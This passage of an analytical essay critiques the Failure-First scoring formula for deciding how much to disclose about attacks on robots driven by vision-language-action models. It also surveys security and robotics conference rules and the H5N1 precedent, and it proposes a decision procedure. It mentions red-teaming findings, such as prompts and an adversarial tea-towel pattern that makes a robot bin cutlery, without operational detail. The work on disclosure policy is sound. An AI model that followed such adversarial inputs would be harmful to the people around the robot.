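- $P$ is deployment proximity, from purely theoretical systems (0) to systems already in wide use near people (5).
- $D$ is defensive actionability, from no known defense (0) to an available patch (5).
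- $O$ is operational specificity, from a pattern (0) to a fully reproducible attack (5).

The result determines what the researcher should do.

| Score | Recommended action |
|---|---|
| Above 8 | Publish the pattern immediately and notify government safety institutes |
| Above 4, up to 8 | Notify affected organizations, give them time to prepare, then publish the pattern |
| Above 1, up to 4 | Publish in a peer-reviewed venue at the normal pace, without the operational detail |
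| 1 or below | Keep an internal record |

One of the worked examples from Failure-First is a collection of tested attacks on VLA models. It scores the consequence at 5 because the attacks could move real robots, and proximity at 3 because few robots with such models work near people yet. Defensive actionability is 1 because no defense is ready for commercial use. Operational specificity is 4 because the collection includes specific prompts:

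$$U=\frac{5\times3\times(1-1/5)}{1+4}=2.4$$

A score of 2.4 means publishing at the normal pace with the prompts removed. But removing the prompts also lowers $O$. If the researcher describes the same weakness only as a pattern, $O$ is 0 and the score becomes 12, which means publishing immediately.

| Operational specificity of the write-up | Score | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | Publish the pattern immediately |
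| 1 | 6 | Notify first, then publish the pattern |
| 2 | 4 | Publish at the normal pace |
| 3 | 3 | Publish at the normal pace |
| 4 | 2.4 | Publish at the normal pace |
| 5 | 2 | Publish at the normal pace |

The robots and the danger are the same in every row, so the score depends on what the document contains as well as on the weakness. This makes the score harder for a researcher to use when deciding what the document should contain.

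Failure-First scores the unedited material and then applies the slower schedule to the edited paper. It would be more sensible to score each version separately. The score of 12 would mean that the pattern should be published now, and the score of 2.4 would mean that there is no hurry to release the prompts.

### Testing the formula

If somebody finds a good defense against these attacks and $D$ rises from 1 to 4, the score of the pattern-level version falls from 12 to 3. Yet Failure-First says elsewhere in the proposal that a new defense should make disclosure more urgent, because defenders can then act on what is disclosed.

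The problem is worst when a patch exists, because $D$ is then 5 and the score is zero however dangerous the weakness is. The recommended action is to keep an internal record, so a researcher who followed this advice would never tell owners to install the patch. The formula combines how much danger remains with how useful a warning would be, but one can rise while the other falls.

The formula omits the fifth score, novelty. Failure-First says that the case for full disclosure becomes stronger once another group publishes the same finding, because withholding it no longer keeps it secret. The finding's novelty score would then fall, but $U$ would stay the same.

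The proposal's highest-scoring example, at 16, is the observation that the abilities that make a robot useful also make it dangerous. This is partly because the score leaves out novelty. Failure-First admits that the intuition is not new and claims novelty only for stating it formally. The observation may well deserve publication, but it is odd for it to rank as more urgent than a set of working attacks.

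The exception for releasing operational detail almost never applies. Failure-First would allow such a release only if the score is above 8 and the researcher has a specific justification. The numerator can't exceed 25, so the highest possible score is 8.3 when $O$ is 2 and 6.25 when $O$ is 3. A write-up with enough detail for an $O$ of 3 or more therefore can't qualify. The older method is more practical here because it allows release once defenses exist or an agreed delay has passed.

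The score is also sensitive to small disagreements. If other researchers assessed the same VLA attacks and each of their four scores differed from the original by no more than one point, their result could be anywhere from 0.8 to 5. That range covers three tiers, from keeping an internal record to notifying affected organizations.

Failure-First calls the formula "illustrative, not validated". It acknowledges that nobody has calibrated it against expert judgment or checked whether different people would give similar scores, and that the framework comes from a single project's experience. Further testing could improve the thresholds, but fixing the treatment of patches and novelty would require replacing the formula or dropping it.

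### What conferences require

Conferences also influence how much a researcher publishes, because they can reject a paper that breaks their rules. Security and robotics conferences have different rules, and a paper about attacking a robot could go to either.

For its 2026 security symposium, USENIX required authors to include an ethics appendix and attest that their plans for after publication were ethical. According to *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025), the ethics analysis had to be based on stakeholders, the people and organizations that the research could affect.

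USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) relaxes this rule for the 2027 symposium. The ethics appendix is now optional but "strongly encouraged", and reviewers can still reject a paper on ethical grounds. Authors must still include an open science appendix that describes the paper's *artifacts*, such as code, data and models, or explains why they can't provide them. A team therefore has to give a reason for withholding its attack code, but doesn't have to discuss the consequences of releasing it.

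USENIX accepts "adversarial risk" as a reason to keep artifacts private, but asks authors to show them to the reviewers in confidence if possible, which gives a pattern-level paper some independent scrutiny. This approach improves on USENIX Security's *Ethics and open science policy*, under which authors who do not share their artifacts publicly and permanently face immediate rejection. Read literally, that policy would rule out pattern-only reporting.

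The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P) focuses more on vendors. For 2027, it requires authors to disclose vulnerabilities by the time they reply to reviewers, except in unusual cases. A research ethics committee examines papers that reviewers flag. Authors who develop a new kind of attack should also discuss how someone could use it to cause harm.

A vendor may get less than the usual 90 days for a repair even if the researcher meets the deadline. IEEE S&P's *IEEE Security and Privacy Symposium 2026* has the same rule. In the first of that year's two submission cycles, authors' replies were due on August 25, 2025, and final papers on October 17. A team that waited until the last permitted day to notify the vendor would have given it only 53 days before the final paper was due.

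USENIX lets authors request an embargo until the symposium opens on August 11, 2027, almost seven months after the first group of final papers is due. IEEE S&P can delay the release of exploits when it checks a paper's artifacts, but it won't check artifacts that will never become public. So researchers who plan to withhold an attack permanently can't use that process to have their results reproduced.

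Robotics conferences give less guidance. The *Instruction for Authors* for the 2026 Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL) calls for a section on limitations and failure modes. It strongly encourages authors to include every detail others would need to reproduce their work, with no exception for attacks. The call for papers for the International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA) sets rules for authors' use of AI but has none on disclosing vulnerabilities.

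| Conference | Discussion of ethics | Telling the vendor | Code and other materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2027 | Strongly encouraged | No deadline given | Public release expected, with an explanation for anything withheld |
| IEEE S&P 2027 | Required | Required before the end of the authors' reply period, with rare exceptions | Sharing strongly encouraged |
| CoRL 2026 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Full detail for reproduction strongly encouraged |
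| ICRA 2026 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The table covers only the instructions to authors. The organizations that run the robotics conferences may have wider ethics policies, but a researcher who relied only on those instructions could publish a working attack on a robot without being prompted to contact its maker.

### The H5N1 influenza papers

Biologists have tried a stronger form of review, in which an outside board advises on what to leave out. In 2011, two teams submitted papers on altered H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. Ron Fouchier led one team in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in the United States and Japan. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review both papers.

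In December 2011, the board recommended publishing the general findings without the details that would let somebody repeat the experiments. This was close to pattern-level reporting. But some scientists, such as those who monitor bird flu for dangerous mutations, had good reason to see the details. The government therefore said it would work on a way to give restricted access to people with a legitimate need.

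No such system was ready in time. It would have needed rules on which scientists in which countries qualified, who would hold the details, and how to stop recipients from passing them on. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting concluded that nobody could set up a practical system quickly, so they favored publishing the papers in full after a delay.

The board reviewed revised versions in March and changed its advice. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Its reasons included that the revised papers did not appear to enable immediate misuse and that knowledge of the mutations could help with monitoring. Both papers had appeared by the end of June, and restricted access never took effect for them.

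Two of biology's main safeguards existed before this dispute, although Failure-First treats them as results of it. The Fink Report, an influential American study of how people could misuse biological research, came out several years earlier, and the biosafety committees at research institutions date from the 1970s. Biology already had an oversight system, but the argument over these details reached a crisis only after the experiments were finished and the papers written.

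Robot researchers can avoid part of this problem by deciding before the tests who will hold the operational detail and who may see it. Otherwise, they may have to choose between releasing an attack to everyone and keeping it from the defenders who need it. The comparison with H5N1 is limited because repeating those experiments required a specialized laboratory, while some attacks on robots require only a spoken sentence. A pandemic could also do far more harm than most attacks on a robot.

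### A decision procedure in words

A researcher can decide how much to publish without using a score. The procedure below is a judgment based on the evidence so far, and nobody has validated it either.

1. Before testing, work out what a defender could do with the result, and run the least dangerous test that would provide it. Choose who will hold any sensitive material.
2. Find out who can repair the weakness or reduce the danger. Give each of them the detail they need, and agree on a publication date with anyone who can make a repair.
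3. Write the pattern-level finding first. Include any precautions that owners can take, and plan to publish it by the agreed date.
4. Consider each piece of operational detail separately. Publish it if defenders need it and attackers would gain little from it. If both would gain a lot, share it only with an independent evaluator or vetted testers. If defenders would gain little, withhold it.
5. Ask somebody with no stake in the result to challenge the decision. Record the reasons and set a date to review them.

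In the fourth step, the researcher compares what attackers and defenders would gain, because asking only whether a finding could cause harm doesn't narrow the choice. Lent and colleagues discuss a checklist on which language researchers answer whether anyone could use their work for military purposes, oppression or manipulation. They point out that in security research the answer will typically be yes.

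Three invented cases show how the procedure works:

- *An obvious family.* A household robot puts a chair away when asked, even if somebody is about to sit on it.
- *A non-obvious family.* A specially calculated pattern on a tea towel makes one VLA model put the cutlery in the trash.
- *A fixable device flaw.* A robot that throws balls for a dog accepts commands from any phone nearby.

| Decision | Chair | Tea towel | Ball thrower |
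|---|---|---|---|
| Who hears first | Companies that make similar robots | The model's developer and robot makers known to use it | The robot's maker |
| What to publish | The pattern and a few examples, without a long delay | The pattern, the success rate and the conditions, after giving notice | The pattern and update instructions, when the update is ready |
| What to withhold from the public | A tested list of reliable phrasings | The printed pattern and the program that calculates it | The commands and code, at least until most owners have updated |
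| Who can have the detail | Makers testing a repair | An independent evaluator and vetted testers | The maker, from the first report |

Anyone who has watched the household robot work could think of the chair prank, so keeping it secret would mainly leave owners and manufacturers uninformed. Once they know about it, manufacturers can make the robot check for people nearby before it moves furniture, and families can avoid giving the instruction while someone is sitting down. A few examples in the paper would help engineers understand the problem without teaching pranksters much.

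The tea towel is the hardest case, because attackers and defenders would both gain a lot from the program that calculates the pattern. Under the fourth step, only an independent evaluator and vetted testers should receive the program. Before submitting the paper, the researcher should decide how to store the program and how often the evaluator will retest robots. At USENIX Security, the researcher would explain what is private and why in the appendix on open science.

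The ball thrower's flaw is a standard case for coordinated disclosure, although the formula would score it zero once the update is ready. If the maker misses the deadline, the researcher should publish the pattern and tell owners to switch the robot off when they aren't using it. The commands can stay private, because owners don't need them to switch the robot off.

Deciding how much to publish about a flaw can be harder when people depend on the machine, especially if its manufacturer no longer exists. Lent and colleagues describe a thought experiment about a vulnerable medical implant whose maker has gone out of business. Telling patients respects their right to decide about their own bodies, while staying silent spares them worry about something nobody can repair. The owner of a ball thrower can unplug it, so they should be told about the flaw. A person who walks with a powered exoskeleton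 may have no safe substitute. In that case, the researcher could first tell an emergency response team, which could work with clinics on practical advice.

### When to reconsider

A disclosure decision can go out of date and need revisiting. The first four triggers below come from Failure-First, although the responses to them are partly new. The last two triggers are new.

- A defense becomes available. Tell owners how to get it, and reconsider releasing the detail once most of them have installed it.
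- Another team publishes the attack. Withholding the same material now protects very little, so release whatever would help defenders test their systems.
- The robots move closer to people. A weakness that was tolerable in a fenced-off warehouse may be urgent if the same robot starts work in a nursery school.
- An accident or near miss occurs that the weakness might explain. Contact the operator and the investigators immediately, even if the agreed publication date is months away.
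- The maker misses its deadline. Publish the pattern with any available precautions, unless the maker has a convincing plan and needs only a little longer.
- The private material leaks. Warn everyone who received the original notice, because their estimate of the danger is now too low.

The researcher may not hear about any of these events, so the decision also needs a fixed review date. Six months is a reasonable starting point for a weakness with no patch, or less if the robots are already in people's homes. A researcher who is unsure about one detail can withhold it until the first review, since they can release it later but can't take it back once it is public.
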